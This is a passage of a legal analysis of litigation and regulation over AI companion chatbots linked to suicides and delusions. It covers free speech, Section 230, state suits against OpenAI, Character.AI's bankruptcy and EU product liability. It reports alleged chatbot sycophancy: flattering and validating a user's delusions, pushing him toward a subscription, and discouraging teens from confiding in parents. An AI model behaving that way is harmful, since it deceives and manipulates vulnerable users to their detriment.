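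The free speech argument is stronger than Character Technologies made it look. If a chatbot's words were not speech, a state could ban ChatGPT from criticising the governor or explaining how to get an abortion. Readers also have First Amendment rights of their own, which do not depend on the writer's. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive political material from abroad without asking whether the foreign sender had First Amendment rights. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), it struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, so interactive entertainment for teenagers is also protected.

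Developers can also point to the human choices behind a chatbot's output. OpenAI's employees write rules about how ChatGPT should discuss suicide and then train it to follow them, much as an editor gives instructions to a writer. An award of damages can restrict speech as effectively as a ban. Faced with large verdicts, a developer might stop its chatbot from discussing suicide at all, including with a grieving parent or a student reading *Hamlet*.

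If the replies are protected speech, the families may have to meet the incitement test from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which lets the government punish advocacy of illegal action only if the speech is directed at producing imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. Judges have applied the test to suits that blame media for self-inflicted harm. In *Herceg v. Hustler Magazine* (1987), a federal appeals court overturned a verdict against a magazine after a 14-year-old died while apparently copying a dangerous practice it had described.

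Most of the chatbot suits would fail the incitement test. Months of validation are not a call for imminent action, and OpenAI did not intend for anyone to kill himself. A message sent minutes before a death might meet the imminence and likelihood requirements, but not the intent requirement. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) argues that the First Amendment would probably defeat most injury claims, including negligence claims, unless the plaintiffs could prove incitement.

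### The families' replies

The families can answer that the incitement test was designed for political agitators and does not cover every harmful use of words. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeal court let relatives of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014) concerned a man who had encouraged suicidal people online to kill themselves. The Minnesota Supreme Court struck down the state's bans on advising and encouraging suicide, but upheld the ban on assisting it and accepted that words alone could be assistance. The highest court in Massachusetts also rejected Michelle Carter's free speech defence.

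These cases help the families less than they seem to. Carter and the man in Minnesota knew whom they were addressing, and the publisher in *Rice* had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help murderers. *Melchert-Dinkel* even creates a problem for the claims under California's assisted suicide statute, since two of the statute's three verbs are "advises" and "encourages".

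*Weirum*, the radio contest case, is a better precedent for the plaintiffs because the court held the station liable for negligence alone. The California Supreme Court rejected the station's First Amendment defence in a few lines, reasoning that the Constitution does not excuse physical injury just because someone caused it with words. A chatbot's live, individual replies are more like that broadcast than like a magazine article. OpenAI would answer that the contest told listeners what to do to win a prize, whereas a long conversation about despair is much closer to the discussion of ideas that the First Amendment protects.

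The families could also focus on features whose safety doesn't depend on what the chatbot writes, such as age checks, limits on long sessions and parental controls. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify their users' ages. A state could not necessarily require the same for every chatbot, but the decision would have helped Garcia, who complained about sexual conversations with a 14-year-old. But this approach can leave out the most damaging evidence. An argument about age checks doesn't help an adult's family, and a claim that ChatGPT should not have validated a delusion is unavoidably about what it wrote.

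Developers also face a tension between their free-speech and negligence defences. To show that a chatbot's replies are speech, OpenAI would want to emphasise how carefully its employees shaped them, but to defend a negligence claim, it would rather present the worst replies as accidents that nobody intended or foresaw. Both accounts could be true, since an editor can miss a mistake, but the families' lawyers would certainly quote one against the other.

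Later rulings on chatbots have settled little of this. Judge Seeborg's decision in the Soelberg case concerned which court should proceed, and Judge Kahn's order in the stalking case was temporary. OpenAI has raised the First Amendment in a suit over the Florida State University shooting. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reported in October 2026 that the plaintiff, whose husband died in the attack, had replied that the amendment does not protect the company's conduct. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a law professor's post about the Garcia ruling on Eric Goldman's blog, warned that such early victories might give plaintiffs "false hope".

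### Why Section 230 fits poorly

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, when the typical problem was an offensive message that a customer had posted on a company's service. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by someone else, so Facebook can usually avoid liability for a user's post. The statute does not protect a company from claims about information that it created, even in part.

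Section 230 protects companies from liability for content that someone else provides. A chatbot developer has trouble meeting that condition because the user writes the prompts but the developer's model composes the answers. During a Supreme Court argument in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-written text goes beyond selecting or arranging other people's content and so would not be protected. The statute's two main drafters, Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, have also said that it does not cover generative AI. None of these comments is binding, and Conway's order in Garcia's case did not discuss Section 230.

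The defence has a better chance when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word, because the page's author provided the information. It also has a better chance on Character.AI when users write a character's name and description, since the company could argue that a user was responsible for a cruel or manipulative character. Garcia alleged that these custom characters still relied mainly on the company's programming and training data. A developer might also argue that everything its model writes comes from text by other people, but a journalist also learns from other people's writing and is still responsible for her articles.

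In the California social media cases, by contrast, other users wrote or filmed nearly everything the plaintiffs saw, so the judges had to separate the platforms' design from that content. The Ninth Circuit had already done this in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which parents blamed a fatal crash on a Snapchat feature that displayed the user's speed. The court held that Section 230 did not apply because the parents objected to the feature itself rather than to anyone's message.

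In November 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal social media cases, assessed the platforms' features one by one. She allowed claims over weak parental controls and age checks, but ruled that Section 230 barred claims over endless feeds because the feeds were part of publishing other people's posts. Conway cited her decision as an example of a court treating such functions as products, and also cited a California state judge's finding in *Jacobs v. Meta* that Facebook was more like a service.

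Even if a plaintiff suing over ChatGPT's own words doesn't have to separate design from content to overcome a Section 230 defence, the distinction still matters in the product liability and First Amendment arguments. Awkwardly, the families want the replies to count as OpenAI's own words under Section 230 but as the behaviour of a defective product in their other arguments.

### California's AB 316

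The California law AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to any defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Such a defendant can't argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

AB 316 rules out an argument that OpenAI might otherwise have made: that nobody at the company wrote or approved a particular reply, and that the model's own unpredictable behaviour broke the causal link between the company and the death. The law also covers companies that build on another developer's model, so the maker of a companion app couldn't escape liability by arguing that the model it licensed had acted on its own.

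AB 316 leaves the other defences in place, so a company can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. It cannot argue that the model acted on its own, but it might argue that no careful developer could have predicted this kind of reply, and it could use much of the same evidence to do so. AB 316 also does not supply the deliberate intent that the assisted suicide statute requires, because it removes an excuse without treating the model's behaviour as an employee's.

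It is also unclear whether AB 316 applies to the earliest cases. Adam Raine and the four people whose families sued in November 2025 all died before it took effect, and California laws generally do not apply to past events unless the legislature clearly intended them to. The families could answer that AB 316 only regulates what a defendant may argue at trial, and that their trials have not yet happened. The dispute may make little difference in *Raine*, because OpenAI's main arguments there do not depend on the model having acted autonomously.

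## How regulators and legislators act without proving individual causation

A state can sue OpenAI for misleading the public about ChatGPT without proving that ChatGPT caused anyone's death. By late October 2026 ten US states had sued the company, mostly under consumer protection laws. Those laws prohibit the misleading statement or unfair practice itself, so a state doesn't have to prove specific causation, which is often the hardest step for a family that sues.

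### What a state has to prove instead

Suppose a company advertises a child's car seat as crash-tested without having tested it. A regulator can stop the advertisement and seek a penalty before any child is hurt, but a parent who sues over a child's death in a crash also has to prove that a better seat would have saved the child.

According to the state's complaint against OpenAI, a company acts deceptively under Florida law if what it says, does or leaves out would probably mislead a reasonable customer and leave that customer worse off. The state has to prove what the company told people or left out, how a reasonable person would have understood it, and why that was misleading, but it doesn't have to produce a customer who believed it. The company can argue that the statement was true or was only vague praise that nobody would rely on.

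A practice can also be unfair even if the company told no lies. Under the usual test, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that its benefits do not outweigh. Federal law also covers practices that are only likely to cause such injury. General causation therefore still matters, because the state needs some evidence that the practice hurts people. But that evidence can come from users as a group, and the injury can be lost money, as when a mother buys a subscription because of a false safety claim, even if her son is unharmed.

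The remedies are different too. A judge can order the company to change its product or advertising and to pay penalties to the state. Such an order would not establish that ChatGPT caused a particular teenager's death, so his parents would still have to prove causation to win damages.

### Florida's complaint

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally on 1 June 2026. State prosecutors had already opened a separate criminal investigation after reading the Florida State University gunman's chat logs, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Four of the civil suit's ten counts are under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The others are negligence, gross negligence, two product liability claims, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

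The state's lawyers object most directly to OpenAI's statements about safety. They quote a post on the company's LinkedIn page, "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", and its description of safety as core to its mission. The mission statement is probably too vague to support a claim. The LinkedIn post is easier to test, because an investigator can open a teenager's account, keep the default settings and see what ChatGPT writes. OpenAI could still argue that it promised only to help keep teens safe. The lawyers also allege that OpenAI claimed to test its models adequately while undermining safety for profit. Proving that would depend on the company's internal records.

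Florida alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be sycophantic so that people would keep talking, provide training data and buy subscriptions. Its lawyers cite a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is hard to interpret, since "yes" is often the right answer. The evidence is more specific in the case of Allan Brooks, who is also suing OpenAI himself. A former OpenAI safety researcher found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86 per cent of their exchanges and flattered him in 91 per cent. Florida alleges that ChatGPT told Brooks he needed a paid subscription to develop his imaginary mathematical discovery, and that he bought one immediately. If so, he suffered a financial loss that a court could recognise under consumer protection law without deciding whether ChatGPT had made him ill.

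The claims about dependence are broader. Florida argues that ChatGPT falsely represents itself as having human characteristics by using "I" and emotional language. Most adults know they are talking to software, so a judge may doubt that this misleads a reasonable consumer. The argument is stronger for children, since courts can consider how a practice would affect the group it targets. As evidence of addiction, Florida's lawyers cite research on teenagers' Reddit posts and the link between heavy use and loneliness in the trial by Fang and colleagues. Neither can establish that ChatGPT caused the problem. Some of the other studies they cite concern chatbots in general, and the lawyers don't name the chatbot in one example about a girl hearing voices.

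Another count concerns data from children under 13. Federal law requires online services to get a parent's consent before knowingly collecting these children's personal information. Florida brings this count under state law instead, arguing that breaking the federal law is also an unfair practice. To prove it, the state would need evidence of what OpenAI knew and collected, but not any child's medical records.

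The maximum penalty is $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The total depends on what the judge counts as one violation. Ten misleading advertisements would cost the company at most $100,000 if the judge counted each advertisement, but up to $10 billion if the judge counted each of a million users who saw them. Florida also wants damages, and court orders requiring the company to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and to get parental consent for young children's data.

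Florida's case still depends partly on causation. In the negligence and product liability counts, its lawyers allege that OpenAI's conduct was a "proximate cause" of harm to the state and its citizens. If they can't prove that, they could lose those counts and still win on the claims about OpenAI's safety statements. OpenAI contests similar allegations in the families' suits.

### The October suits

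On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. Texas followed on 23 October. Bernard and Hendrix found that the eight states share the same lawyers and that large passages of their complaints are identical. Texas shares a lawyer, Ashley Keller, with Florida, and some of its allegations repeat Florida's almost word for word. The ten suits, counting Florida's, therefore represent far fewer than ten independent investigations, although each gives a separate court a chance to rule.

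| Suit | Main laws | What the state wants |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, 1 June | Consumer protection, negligence, product liability, fraud, public nuisance | Penalties, damages, an end to misleading safety claims, parental consent for under-13s' data |
| Eight states, 14 October | Each state's consumer protection law; also privacy law in some, such as Montana | Penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT; some also want limits on self-improving models |
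| Texas, 23 October | Deceptive Trade Practices Act and a children's online safety law, the SCOPE Act | A block on minors' access and outside approval of new models |

The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI told parents ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents or friends, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Like Florida, the states also object to ChatGPT's agreeable, human-like manner. Some of their demands have little to do with mental health. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reported that some states want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless the developer can show they are aligned with human values.

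OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect, and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. Newsroom America reported that the company wanted to work with states on rules for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August, may partly answer the states' complaints. Fortune noted that all the alleged incidents might date from before the launch. That would not excuse earlier misleading statements, but a judge deciding whether to order changes would want to know how the current product behaves. The states say it is far from clear that the new version is safer.

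At a press conference, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, criticised Altman for recently telling Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). The remark sounds callous beside the death of a child, but it isn't an admission of unfairness, because the legal test also weighs benefits against injuries. The states would still have to show that the injuries outweighed the benefits, or that OpenAI could have prevented the injuries with little loss to other users.

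Texas is seeking the most drastic remedy. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, reported that the attorney general asked for a court-appointed evaluator who would have to approve every new model. A judge could find OpenAI's advertising misleading and still refuse this, since correcting the advertising might be enough. Klibanoff also noted that Elon Musk, who owns a competing chatbot, was helping to fund Paxton's campaign for the US Senate. Paxton's office had already opened an investigation in August 2025 into whether Character.AI and Meta were misleadingly marketing chatbots as mental health tools.

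### The Federal Trade Commission

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, began a study of how companion chatbots affect children and teenagers. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character Technologies, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how they test for harm before and after release, make money from engagement, create characters, enforce age limits and use personal data. The FTC can demand such information without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. These studies usually end in a report, but investigators can use what they learn to bring cases later.

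The FTC's demands in 2026 were part of an investigation into possible violations. The agency confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The subpoenas reportedly covered documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that people at other AI companies had also received demands for testimony. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design. The investigation's known subjects are broad, so it may produce little about suicide or delusions.

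The FTC can get internal documents that a bereaved family might wait years for, but it has less power than the states to punish a first offence. It generally can't fine a company for an unfair or deceptive practice unless the company has also broken a specific rule or an earlier order. In 2021 the Supreme Court also took away the FTC's main way of recovering consumers' money directly through the federal courts. The FTC can still order a company to stop, and it can seek more than $50,000 per violation under the children's privacy rule.

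State attorneys general also send warning letters. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to AI companies demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs", according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), written by lawyers at the corporate law firm O'Melveny. After receiving the letter, a company would struggle to deny that it should have known about the risk.

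### Character.AI's limits on minors and its bankruptcy

Before any court ordered it to change its product, Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended conversations with its characters for users under 18 and introduce new age checks. The company called these "extraordinary steps" and more conservative than those of many competitors. Kentucky sued it a few months later, in what Bloomberg Government describes as the first state action over an AI chatbot. The state alleges that the company misled parents about the app's safety and that the app's age checks were easy to avoid. It is seeking an injunction, penalties and the company's profits.

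On 12 October 2026 Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. CBS News reported that its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". He did not say how much the lawsuits contributed, so the bankruptcy is poor evidence that liability alone ruined the company.

Two days later, 40 attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale should protect children and private conversations. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that the company had restricted minors voluntarily. The states thought the restrictions were incomplete and that a new owner could reverse them. Kentucky had not yet won an injunction that the states could enforce, so they had to ask for safety conditions in the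 sale.

By late November, Disney had offered $20 million for a licence to Character.AI's technology, and Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had offered $10 million for the consumer app and its user data. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports the states' estimate that the data include chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of which belong to users registered as minors. The $10 million offer comes to less than 50 cents per US account, with the app included. The data also include risk scores that the company gave to users it had flagged.

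Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected that the buyer would not have to honour Character.AI's privacy promises or users' requests to delete their chats. The company said its privacy policy still protected users, who could delete their accounts or download their data. At the states' request, the court ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman to examine the sale. The ombudsman dropped an objection to the bidder, Smirks and Pangs, after it disclosed that a New York investment firm was backing it, but the states' concerns about how it would use the data remained. An auction was due on 1 December if other bidders qualified.

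Families with unresolved claims may want the opposite of what the states are asking for. A parent might reasonably want a company to delete everything a child told a chatbot, but those chats, along with the risk scores, could be the best evidence in a lawsuit. The court could have an independent custodian keep the relevant records and bar the buyer from using them.

### What insolvency does to a claim

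A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. A family that has not settled must submit a claim to the bankruptcy court before a deadline. Federal law still entitles the family to have a disputed death or injury claim tried in a district court. But a verdict would only set the size of the claim, and the company might not have enough money to pay it.

Lenders with a right to particular assets are paid first, followed by the costs of the bankruptcy and some debts such as unpaid wages. Injury victims usually share what is left with ordinary creditors. Suppose the two deals bring in $30 million, $18 million goes to lenders and costs, and the remaining claims total $120 million. Each remaining creditor would get 10 cents on the dollar, so a family with a $5 million claim would receive $500,000. Insurance could add to this. A family that settled earlier but never received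 the full payment would also have to claim the unpaid amount as a creditor.

The pause usually doesn't protect other defendants, such as a company that supplied the model or an executive who approved the design. In the bankruptcy of the opioid maker Purdue Pharma, the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that a reorganisation plan can't shield people outside the bankruptcy from victims' claims unless the victims consent. Families who have not settled could therefore still sue a solvent partner, but they would have to prove that the partner itself was responsible.

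When a company files for bankruptcy, a state can usually continue a case against it to protect the public and ask the court to set a penalty, but the state can't collect that penalty ahead of other creditors. If Character Technologies went bankrupt, Kentucky could still win an injunction against it. The injunction would do little if the company had already sold the app, unless it also bound the new owner. Buyers in bankruptcy often acquire assets free of the old company's debts, so the terms of the sale could matter more to current users than a later judgment against the seller.

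### Laws written for chatbots

*Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, by the privacy group EPIC, argues that "No law has an AI exemption". But general laws leave judges to decide after the fact what a safe chatbot should have done. Legislators have begun to write specific duties, which are much easier to check.

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators of companion chatbots must have and publish a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring users to crisis services. They must make clear that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. When they know that a user is a minor, they must also take steps to prevent sexual content and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. From July 2027 they must report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

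New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a similar protocol for suicidal thoughts. It also requires that users be reminded at the start of a conversation, and every three hours, that the companion isn't human. Washington and Oregon passed laws in 2026 that take effect in January 2027. Washington's goes further on engagement-seeking behaviour, banning techniques that manipulate minors into prolonging an emotional relationship with a chatbot. In Congress, the GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors, and the AI LEAD Act would create a federal right to sue over defective AI.

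| Law or bill | Main duty | Who may sue | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Suicide protocol, AI notice, breaks for known minors | Injured users | A violation and an injury resulting from it |
| New York companion law | Suicide protocol, regular AI notice | The attorney general | A missing protocol or notice |
| Washington's 2026 law | Similar duties, plus limits on manipulating minors | The attorney general and some consumers | A violation; consumers must also show lost money or property |
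| Oregon's 2026 law | Similar duties on notice, suicide and minors | Injured users | A violation and an injury resulting from it |
| GUARD Act, as introduced | Age checks; no companions for minors | Federal and state attorneys general | A violation of the ban or the age-check rules |
| AI LEAD Act, as introduced | Reasonably safe design and warnings | Injured people and attorneys general | A defect that caused harm |

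New York's attorney general could seek up to $15,000 a day from a company with no suicide protocol, even if no user had mentioned suicide. SB 243 lets users claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. They don't have to prove the size of their loss to get the $1,000, but they still have to connect an injury to the violation. A family seeking millions for a death would therefore face much the same dispute over causation as the families already suing OpenAI. Washington's law may help such a family even less, because the state's consumer protection statute generally doesn't cover personal injury.

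It is also unclear which assistants these laws cover. California's definition depends partly on whether a chatbot can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which ChatGPT arguably can. New York's covers systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a personal dialogue. OpenAI could argue that it designed ChatGPT for general use, even if some people treat it as a friend.

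A company could comply with most of these duties and still have a dangerous chatbot. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, so a rule that required only referrals might not have changed much in his case. If California's annual reports contain only the number of referrals, they won't show what the chatbot wrote after each one. Washington's ban on manipulative techniques is closer to the behaviour the families complain about, but it is harder to enforce, because deciding whether a sympathetic reply was manipulative takes more judgement than checking whether a reminder appeared after three hours.

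### The EU's revised product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, still requires claimants to prove causation but makes it easier to prove. They don't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. The directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet, so a European court wouldn't have to settle whether a chatbot is a product or a service, the question that is holding up the California cases.

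The directive still excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, under the old directive, that a newspaper was not a defective product after a reader followed its wrong advice about how long to leave grated horseradish on her skin. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot's reply is also information. A claimant would answer that the defect is in the software that generated the reply. The claimant's argument seems stronger when the complaint is about the chatbot's memory or a failed safeguard than when it is about one piece of bad advice.

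Compensation covers death and "medically recognised" damage to psychological health. Psychosis or severe depression could qualify, but loneliness or attachment to a chatbot probably would not without a diagnosed condition.

Suppose a woman in Lyon develops psychosis after months of talking to a new chatbot. Once her lawyers present enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. This might include test results and records of which model she used. The court must presume that the chatbot was defective if the developer refuses, or if she shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.

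A claimant can get a presumption of causation in two ways. If she proves a defect and her illness is of a kind "typically consistent" with it, the court presumes that the defect caused the illness. The second condition could be difficult to meet, because researchers haven't established that sycophantic replies typically lead to psychosis. The other way applies if technical or scientific complexity makes the proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. She must then show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, and the court presumes whichever she would otherwise find too difficult to prove.

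The developer can rebut either presumption, for example with records showing that her delusions began before she used the chatbot. The rules therefore help her more with proving what happened inside the model, which only the developer can examine, than with proving what happened in her life. A court can reduce her compensation if her own fault contributed to the harm, but not because another person, such as a negligent doctor, also contributed. The developer can't avoid liability through its terms of use.

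The directive won't apply to a chatbot that was already on the market by 9 December. An update could count as a new product if it changed the old one substantially, and lawyers will probably argue about which model updates qualify. National courts will also have to decide how much evidence makes a causal link "likely", so it may be years before anyone knows how much easier these cases have become.

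### Objections to the new rules

The free speech objection is weakest against advertising cases. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial claims, so a state can punish a false safety claim without deciding whether a chatbot's replies are speech. Governments can also usually require businesses to disclose plain facts, such as that a companion is an AI. Rules about what a chatbot may write are harder to defend. A duty to prevent suicidal content could lead a cautious company to block someone writing a memoir about her brother's suicide. In 2024 a federal judge temporarily blocked part of the SCOPE Act, the Texas law in Paxton's suit, on free speech grounds because that part required services to keep certain kinds of content from minors.

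A ban on companion chatbots for minors could also take away support from teenagers who have nobody else to talk to. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 in October 2025 but vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, because he feared its broad restrictions could amount to a total ban for minors. His concern is reasonable, since some users credit a chatbot with preventing a suicide attempt and nobody knows how many teenagers would be better or worse off without one. Supporters of a ban can reply that a company should have to show its product is safe for children before selling it to them. More research wouldn't entirely settle that argument, because it is about who should bear the risk while the evidence is incomplete.

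To treat minors differently, a company also has to work out which users are minors. Suppose a chatbot has 9 million adult users and 1 million minors, and the company estimates age from their conversations but misclassifies 5 per cent of each group. It would wrongly restrict 450,000 adults and treat 50,000 minors as adults. Those adults would have to prove their age, perhaps by uploading an identity document or a photo of their face, and some would give up.

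Those documents can leak. In October 2025 the messaging service Discord said that hackers had attacked one of its contractors and might have obtained about 70,000 users' ID photos, submitted in disputes about age. A similar leak from a chatbot company could be worse if it linked someone's name to conversations about suicide. A company can reduce the risk by having an outside service check the document, report only whether the user is over 18, and then delete it. Users would still have to trust both companies to keep their promises.
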